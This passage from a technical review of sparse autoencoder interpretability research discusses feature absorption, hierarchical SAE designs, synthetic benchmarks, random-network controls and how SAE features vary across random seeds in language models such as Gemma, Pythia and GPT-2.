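Suppose activations along one direction are near 0 for text that doesn't mention temperature, near 1 for "warm" and near 3 for "hot". A ReLU latent that is active at 1 must also be active at 0 or at 3, so it can't isolate "warm". Angle doesn't distinguish "warm" from "hot" either, because both lie in the same direction.

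Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data in which each cluster stood for a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most about 0.5 for one that it couldn't. SpaDE reached 1 on both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. SpaDE also had the most specific latents on activations from the image model DINOv2 and from a small language model trained on an artificial grammar.

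The tests used concepts that exclude one another, such as parts of speech or classes of images. The superposition hypothesis concerns many concepts that are present together, so SpaDE's advantage may not carry over. Even when there is a mismatch, latents can identify a concept in combination. If one ReLU latent is active above 0.5 and another above 2, "warm" is the case where only the first is active. The result limits what a single latent can isolate, but it doesn't show whether language models' activations store many concepts in such shapes.

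### Designs that assume a hierarchy

Bussmann and colleagues attribute absorption to a mismatch between concepts that form hierarchies and a sparsity penalty that treats all latents alike. In their Matryoshka design, a small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Suppose this group contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs, the group's reconstruction has a large error, so absorption no longer lowers the loss.

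For first-letter features on Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Explained variance fell only from 72% to 70%. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption comes from shortsighted training objectives and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

But the first group is a very small SAE, so it is prone to hedging. With one latent, its best atom for the animal and dog activations is the mixture $(1, 0.62)$, not $a$. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder weights and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each group's reconstruction error an adjustable weight. In a synthetic example, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group produced nearly perfect features. On Gemma, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger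 group improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

The new weight resembles $\beta$ in a β-VAE. Researchers can find a good value if they have labels, but no single value balances the two errors for every feature. Researchers also choose the group sizes, and the design assumes that general concepts reduce the reconstruction error most when few latents are available. A rare but general concept might therefore be missing from the first group.

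Other designs learn explicit links between general "parent" latents and specific "child" latents. Several allow each child only one parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai et al., 2026) argues that this is too restrictive, since a latent for Korean poetry, for instance, could belong under both "Korean" and "poetry". Its method allows any number of parents. It accepts a set of parents if they are usually active when the child is, if together they resemble the child's contribution to the activation, and if the child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide.

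The method also reverses absorption by moving the part of a child's atom that aligns with its parents back to the parent latents. In the dog example, this would recover $a$ and $d$. This step leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the reconstruction error can't show whether the move was right. If a network stored "dog" as a single direction that merely resembled "animal", the same step would split a real feature in two. Shen and colleagues recovered every link in a synthetic model, which was built to have the hierarchy they assumed.

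In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several hierarchical designs on images. They required, among other things, that a child feature be active only when its parent is, and that the two tend to grow stronger together. Absorption still damaged the hierarchies. Sometimes the parent was inactive when the child was active, and sometimes it weakened as the child grew stronger. So a design that assumes a hierarchy may not reliably produce one.

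### Whether researchers state these assumptions

Locatello and colleagues asked researchers to state their inductive biases and any supervision, and some SAE researchers now do. Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument to the 2019 theorem and list what each design assumes. Bussmann and colleagues call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability" and explain when it fails. But these papers are not a representative sample, because part of their purpose is to criticize existing assumptions.

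Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that most papers report results over a range of L0 values as if all sufficiently low values were equally valid. In doing so, they make an unstated assumption about how many features are present at a time.

Choosing the settings also involves supervision. Labeled tasks supported the L0 of 200, and benchmarks that use labels supported the weight of 0.75. Anyone who adopts these values for another model therefore relies on the labels used for the first. In the disentanglement experiments, such settings transferred poorly between datasets.

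The full set of assumptions behind a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40 might be that the network represents its features as directions, that about 40 are present on an average input, that the dictionary has room for every feature, and that no feature implies another. The first-letter experiments contradict the last assumption.

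## Experiments with known features and with random controls

Researchers can't compare an SAE's features with a language model's true ones, but they have two substitutes. One is to generate data from features they chose and count how many the SAE finds, much as disentanglement researchers did with rendered images. The other is to run the usual tests on something partly random, such as an untrained network. If the random version scores as well as the real one, a high score isn't evidence that the SAE found what the network learned.

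### Counting recovered features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each activation contained about 20 features, which occurred independently. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct dictionary size (3,200 latents) and the correct L0 (20). A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some atom was above 0.8. Random atoms would almost never pass this test, since the closest of 3,200 typically has a similarity of about 0.35.

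| How often features occur | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three designs |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 99.9% | Almost none |
| A few often, many rarely | 43% | 7–9% |

When the features occurred with equal frequency, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but explained 67% of the variance. This is possible because choosing 20 of 3,200 directions leaves a lot of freedom to fit a vector in 100 dimensions. The best of 3,200 random directions typically captures about 12% of a vector's squared length. A method that repeatedly chose the best direction for the remaining error would explain roughly 90% of the variance after 20 choices, even if none of the directions resembled a true feature.

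TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary, so the other designs must have failed for some reason other than the features being impossible to identify. That reason isn't obvious. One might have expected BatchTopK to do better than TopK, because the number of features present varied, mostly between 11 and 29, and BatchTopK allows for this variation while TopK does not.

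In the second test, the most common features occurred about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. The three weaker designs explained about 71% of the variance but found fewer than a tenth of the features. Part of this contrast arises because explained variance gives common features more weight, while the count treats all features alike. The most common 9% of features produce nearly 60% of the variance in these data, and the most common 43% produce almost 99%. An SAE that found only the common features could describe most activations well, but it would be a poor tool for finding rare ones, and signs of dangerous behavior may well be rare.

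The study also shows how much a conclusion can depend on which SAE designs researchers test. An early version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs in general recovered only 9% of the true features. The abstract of the conference version limits this finding to three of four designs.

### Synthetic data with hierarchies and correlations

Independent features are unrealistic, as the dog and animal example showed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger synthetic dataset that includes such relationships. The dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Most features belong to hierarchies, where a feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings, so "dog" never occurs with "bird". Features are also correlated in other ways, and some are much more common than others. The recommended SAE has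 only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with the feature closest to its atom and tested how well the latent detected that feature. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, averaged an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear classifier could therefore detect the features from the activations, but the SAEs did not isolate them as well.

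Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, much as orthogonal matching pursuit does, which makes their encoder more powerful than the usual single-pass encoder. They explained the most variance, but their atoms and latents matched the true features poorly.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. Most designs then explained less of the variance, but the matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their features got worse. This is probably because, as in the 100-dimensional example, a flexible search can combine the wrong atoms into a good approximation when atoms overlap.

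Stronger encoders don't always have this effect. Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder made different runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data, though not on real activations. Their synthetic test used a dictionary of the right size, whereas in SynthSAEBench three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, so a flexible encoder always has leftover error that it can fit with the wrong latents.

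Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with different results:

| Design, with an L0 of 20 | Explained variance | Average similarity of true features to their closest atom |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Matryoshka came last here, and better reconstruction went with better recovery. Korznikov and colleagues used the settings from their own synthetic test and a different score, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable. But if a design can be best in one study and worst in another on the same synthetic features, testing on known features isn't enough to choose a design. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) instead uses SynthSAEBench to test whether common benchmarks can tell good SAEs from deliberately damaged ones.

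### Whether synthetic failures carry over to language models

Synthetic data may not resemble a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated, or what other structure the activations contain. They argue that failures on synthetic data are still informative because the data satisfy the main assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sums of feature directions. A design that fails under this assumption is unlikely to work on a real model.

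This argument works only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, but it may be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their synthetic features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma has far fewer features than that, its features interfere less, and an SAE might separate them more easily.

The 100-dimensional test is also demanding. Hillar and Sommer report that $K$ features, with $k$ present at once, can be recovered from at least $Ck\log(K/k)$ dimensions, for some constant $C$. With 3,200 features and 20 present, $k\log(K/k)$ is about 102, so 100 dimensions are enough only if $C$ is about 1 or less. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, with 73,728 latents and, in the main comparison, an L0 of 160. If Gemma had 73,728 features with 160 present at once, 2,304 dimensions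 would be enough for any $C$ up to about 2.3. A design that fails the synthetic test might therefore still work on Gemma.

Some evidence suggests that SynthSAEBench is realistic. In both SynthSAEBench and language models, Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of feature quality despite poor reconstruction, supervised probes beat SAE latents, and a higher L0 gives latents fewer false negatives but more false positives. These similarities make it more plausible that the synthetic results carry over to real models, although the same pattern could have different causes there.

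Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the assumption that features are directions. Their experiment supports only the first half of that conclusion. It shows that current SAEs would have problems even if the assumption were true, but a language model could also violate the assumption.

### Networks trained on known grammars

Synthetic activations have known features, but they don't come from a trained network. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages, then trained SAEs on the transformers' activations. The three languages were matching brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences. The paper drew an explicit parallel with disentanglement research and argued that SAEs needed similar tests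 on data with known causes.

Knowing the grammar is like knowing the factors behind an image. Researchers know what information a transformer needs to track, such as the number of open brackets, but not how it represents that information. Still, more than 99% of the generated strings followed the rules, so the transformers must have used this information in some form.

Many TopK SAEs had latents that matched the grammar. One latent was active only on adjectives, and another was active exactly when an arithmetic string needed one more expression to be complete. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to find interpretable features.

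Small choices in the training setup had large effects. Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how often it still produced valid strings. For arithmetic, TopK SAEs averaged 99.88% with no normalization and 0% when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalized. They compared this sensitivity to the findings of Locatello and colleagues, but the resemblance is limited. Normalizing the reconstructions left fewer than 1% of strings valid for every language and both kinds of SAE, perhaps because it discards the original scale of the activations. Researchers can notice such a failure without labels, whereas in the disentanglement experiments the quantities that needed no labels gave little indication of which models were good.

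The more important finding was that latents could match the grammar without affecting what the network did. Menon and colleagues fixed the latent for "one more expression needed" at its maximum, at zero, and at the negative of its maximum. If the network had used this latent to decide when to stop, these changes should have made it stop too early or too late. In the reported examples, which needed one, two, four or eight more expressions, the network always generated the right number. Changing the adjective latent also had essentially no effect on the generated sentences.

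*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that interpretability scores can't detect this problem. But some latents do affect the output, as the "short" latent in Gemma did, so researchers need to test each latent they rely on.

Menon and colleagues also tried to train SAEs whose latents do have effects. Let $g$ be the function from an SAE's code to the transformer's output scores, and let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the codes of two similar tokens in the same string. They added this penalty to the loss:

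$$\| g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2) - [\lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)] \|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is small if moving part of the way from one code to the other also moves the output part of the way. It needs no labels, and the researchers took the idea from disentanglement methods that learn from pairs of related images.

With the penalty, changing the adjective latent altered the mix of words as predicted. However, the method found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and none for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues explain this by the penalty's own inductive bias, which favors features with a roughly linear effect on the output. In their grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb always allows the same kinds of next word, while what can follow a noun depends on the rest of the sentence.

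### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a network has to learn anything for its SAE latents to look interpretable. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
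- the model before any training;
- the trained model with random weights of the same average size and spread in place of its own, either including or excluding the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input);
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding.

They gave 100 latents from each SAE an automatic interpretation score, which measured how well a language model could use a latent's description to judge whether the right tokens in a text were marked. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The noise control scored close to chance, so the test didn't give every SAE a high score.

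The scores of trained and random versions were most similar for large models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

The latents themselves differed, as those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. For example, one was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have little in common except the token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents that responded to many tokens still had accurate descriptions. In random models, latents that responded to more tokens usually had less accurate descriptions. An average interpretability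 score doesn't show this difference because single-token latents are easy to describe.

A random network can have interpretable features because it still receives real text and can preserve structure from its inputs. If the input vectors are sparse sums of features, multiplying them by a random matrix changes the atoms but not the code, just as with a linear map between two networks. Heap and colleagues also experimented with small nonlinear networks, where random weights even seemed to make activations sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes in a full transformer.

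An SAE that finds a "Stark" latent in a random network may therefore be describing it correctly, but a high score doesn't show that the network *learned* the feature. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models, and their measurements of token spread suggest that SAEs find some.

The result may also depend on language. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Individual words already carry meaning and most are rare, so a random network can preserve many sparse, meaningful features of text. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on the arrangement of several pieces and need not be sparse in the input.

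### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They used three controls:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random atoms throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder may change its atoms, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the atoms and activation thresholds learn.

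The researchers trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, then compared their interpretability scores and their results on sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they used labels to pick the latent that best separated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately a classifier could detect the concept from that latent. For causal editing, they swapped latent values between two inputs to change one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

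The best control nearly matched the trained SAE on each test, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these figures come from different controls, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one Gemma layer show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
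|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Training usually helped, though often not by much, and no control matched the trained SAE on everything. Across all layers and models, with three seeds each, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly ahead in 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With so few seeds, a gap that isn't significant could still be real.

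Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the probing result arises because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and probing uses the labels to pick the best one. The frozen decoder in the table also wasn't completely random, since its directions were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

The causal editing scores are harder to interpret. Each score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the second Gemma layer and on Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One Llama control explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, but its editing score was still 0.485. On these two layers, a near-tie between trained SAEs and controls therefore mostly shows that the test hardly distinguishes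 a working SAE from a useless one.

On the first Gemma layer, trained SAEs clearly did better than doing nothing, and only the soft-frozen decoder matched them. The soft-frozen control is less random than its name suggests, because an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen atom has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature. But such a close match may not be necessary, since the "short" atom affected Gemma's spelling despite being only weakly aligned with "starts with S".

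A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows an atom to reach a similarity of 0.31 to a new direction. Under that limit, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. With completely fixed atoms, it was 0.554, much closer to the score for doing nothing. The editing results therefore suggest that small learned changes to random directions can be enough, not that random directions work as well as learned ones.

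The frozen encoder is a better control for interpretability because its random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. One seemed to respond to names of sports teams. A convincing example of an interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence that training produced it, although trained SAEs had many more such latents.

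TopK lost its apparent advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained TopK SAE as the other designs' frozen versions came to their trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup. That may be right, but if these tests can't reliably detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they might also miss a real advantage of TopK.

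The soft-frozen control came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of its training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its atoms had barely moved from their random starting directions. The measurements of atom movement cover only the first tenth of training, so the atoms may have moved further later. If atoms generally stay near where they start, SAEs with different random seeds should end up with different dictionaries.

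## How far features depend on the random seed

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different dictionaries, as one would expect if atoms stay close to their random starting directions. Estimates of how much the dictionaries differ vary widely: in one study two runs shared only 30% of their features, while in another the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The estimates vary partly because the studies used different SAEs and partly because they used different criteria for counting two features as the same.

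### How researchers match two dictionaries

Latent 17 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 17 in another, because reordering the latents leaves the reconstructions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to match up the latents before comparing them. They usually compute the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other. Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each atom with the most similar one, so several atoms can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every atom its own partner, and the Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

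Most studies count two atoms as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Such a match almost never happens by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random atoms to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

But features that pass the threshold can still behave differently. In the earlier example with animals and dogs, the true dictionary had the atoms $a$ and $d$, while the dictionary with absorption had $a$ and $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$. The two dog atoms have a similarity of 0.707, so the dictionaries count as identical, yet the animal latent is active on dogs only in the first.

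Paulo and Belrose (2026) used a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched features once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The dog example still narrowly passes, with encoder similarities of 0.707 and 1.

Some researchers report an average instead of a share. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, use

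$$\frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(a_i, b_j)|,$$

where $M$ is a one-to-one matching of the $n$ atoms in each dictionary. An average of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the features recur, since many mediocre matches could give the same number as a mixture of excellent and poor ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids relying on one measure by reporting an average, the share of atoms with a close neighbor, and the share that passes Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

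An average similarity also needs a baseline, because even random dictionaries are somewhat similar. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each score with the score for random atoms. In short training runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of that baseline.

### Why one study found 30% and another 75%

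Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Two runs with different random seeds shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The matched pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with high similarity and one with low, so the result does not depend much on the exact similarity threshold for counting a feature as shared.

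They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. With nine runs to compare, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the runs. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the TopK features were stable and 10% were unstable.

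The 0.75 figure is comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% because both estimate the chance that a feature from one run has a match in another. The unstable share can't be compared with either figure because it leaves out features that reappear in, for example, a third of the runs. An unstable share of 10% therefore doesn't mean that two runs have the other 90% of their features in common.

Several differences could explain the gap between 42% and 75%:

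- **Matching rule.** Gerasimov and colleagues compared only atoms, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbor matching made almost no difference in either study.
- **Dictionary size.** Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had two to eight times as many latents, and they found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew.
- **Model and layer.** Among Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs with 16,384 latents, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B to 22% in an early layer of GPT-2.

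Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues also used Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, and 57% of the features in layer 7 were stable, so the average reappearance rate must have been at least 54%. The other possible reasons are the stricter matching rule, the different activations and the training data. A further doubling of the dictionary raised the unstable share from 10% to 47% in that layer but lowered it from 11% to 5% in layer 4, so no single figure describes the seed dependence of SAEs in general.

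All these figures may also somewhat overstate how well features match across seeds, because both studies gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they note that this probably makes features easier to match. Shared starting weights can make matching easier still. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for its whole published collection of Gemma SAEs, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from their initialization.

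### Which SAE types agree most

Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE types, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 layer. One type, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several limits on the number of active latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
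| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At a similar L0, ReLU SAEs are much more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstruct worse. The tradeoff that Gerasimov and colleagues describe isn't strict, since the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

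Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds shared more features than TopK SAEs did. They suggest that TopK makes training harder because its output jumps when one latent replaces another among the top $k$. Earlier researchers had reported that more than 90% of features recurred across seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest average similarity, about 0.80 for TopK, while their ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents that lowered its average. They also chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement. The disagreement may therefore have more to do with how well each training recipe keeps latents in use than with the activation function.

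Agreement between TopK runs falls as $k$ rises. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable (matched in both of two other runs) at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$, and only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents in the $k = 256$ SAE were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

This is hard to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that most published SAEs are too sparse. In larger models, an L0 of about 200 worked best on their labeled tasks, whereas choosing L0 by seed agreement seems to lead to a much lower value. But Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents may simply be too many for it. Still, a researcher who chose $k$ by agreement alone could end up in the range where, on synthetic data, every latent mixed several features.

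### Whether unstable features are rare and weak

These results may mean that runs agree on the features that matter and differ only on minor ones. Gerasimov and colleagues give the most detailed evidence for this optimistic reading. Their unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The researchers removed random sets of stable and unstable features from the reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to explained variance and GPT-2's predictions.

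Unstable features also respond more often to parts of words, and stable ones to phrases. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

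Song and colleagues found a similar pattern for frequency. The rarest features in their TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, and the most common had 0.96. When they trained SAEs on synthetic data with common and rare features, most of the latents represented the common ones. That leaves too few latents for the rare features, so different runs can represent different rare features.

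But frequency explains only part of the instability. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the least active had none, yet many unmatched latents were more active than latents that recurred in every run. In Lim and colleagues' data, using frequency to tell a random stable feature from a random unstable one gave the right answer only 61% of the time.

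A better predictor was the crowding around a feature, measured by its average similarity to the ten closest features in its own dictionary. This gave the right order 82% of the time, and features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to choose directions. They checked whether features in crowded regions had simply matched a neighbor of their true counterpart. This seems unlikely, because matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had correlations near zero.

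The comparison of stable and unstable features also leaves out the 38% of features in between. At the average frequencies Gerasimov and colleagues report, only about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token would be unstable, and about 38 would be stable. The remaining 20 or so would be features that some runs find and others don't. So even if the unstable features are unimportant, two runs could still encode the same token quite differently, as Nelson and colleagues found when they compared codes.

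Weak features can matter too. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10, but the latent's description scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. Removing this latent would probably barely change the average prediction loss, because few texts contain such citations. Someone studying legal text might still want it, and whether they get it depends on the seed.

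### Different directions in the same subspace

Another optimistic explanation is that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by finding the main directions of one SAE's unstable atoms, then measuring how much of another SAE's unstable atoms lay along them. These directions described the other SAE's atoms almost as well as its own main directions did, even though the individual atoms didn't match.

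They also built a synthetic example in 32 dimensions. Of its 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theory of sparse dictionaries gives reason to expect this, because it can't guarantee unique codes when several atoms lie in the same plane.

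One weakness of this evidence is that the shared region in GPT-2 is large. By one measure, the unstable atoms effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Agreement between seeds on a region that large is a much weaker result than agreement on a plane.

The synthetic example also seems to involve more than a choice of directions within the plane. At a threshold of 0.7, each atom matches everything within 46 degrees on either side, so four evenly spaced atoms in a plane would match every direction in it. Twenty atoms spread around the plane should have reappeared nearly always, so the learned atoms must have partly left the plane or crowded together within it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the example shows one possible cause of instability and does not prove that this cause explains every unstable feature in a real model.

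If the explanation is right, the region is real, but the individual latents in it are as arbitrary as the rotated factors in the 2019 theorem, where "size" and "brightness" fit the images no better than two mixtures of them. Researchers could then study the region as a whole, but they would have no good reason to name each latent.

### Larger dictionaries and more data

If SAEs found a network's basic features, a larger SAE should keep the features of a smaller one and add new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others had much the same function as existing latents and could replace them.

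Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAE features are neither complete nor indivisible, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of basic features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. The guarantee covers only features that are common enough compared with all the features left out of the dictionary combined.

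To test this, they trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. For one of the models, Google's Gemini embedding model, they also repeated some runs with another seed:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in a run with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
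|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

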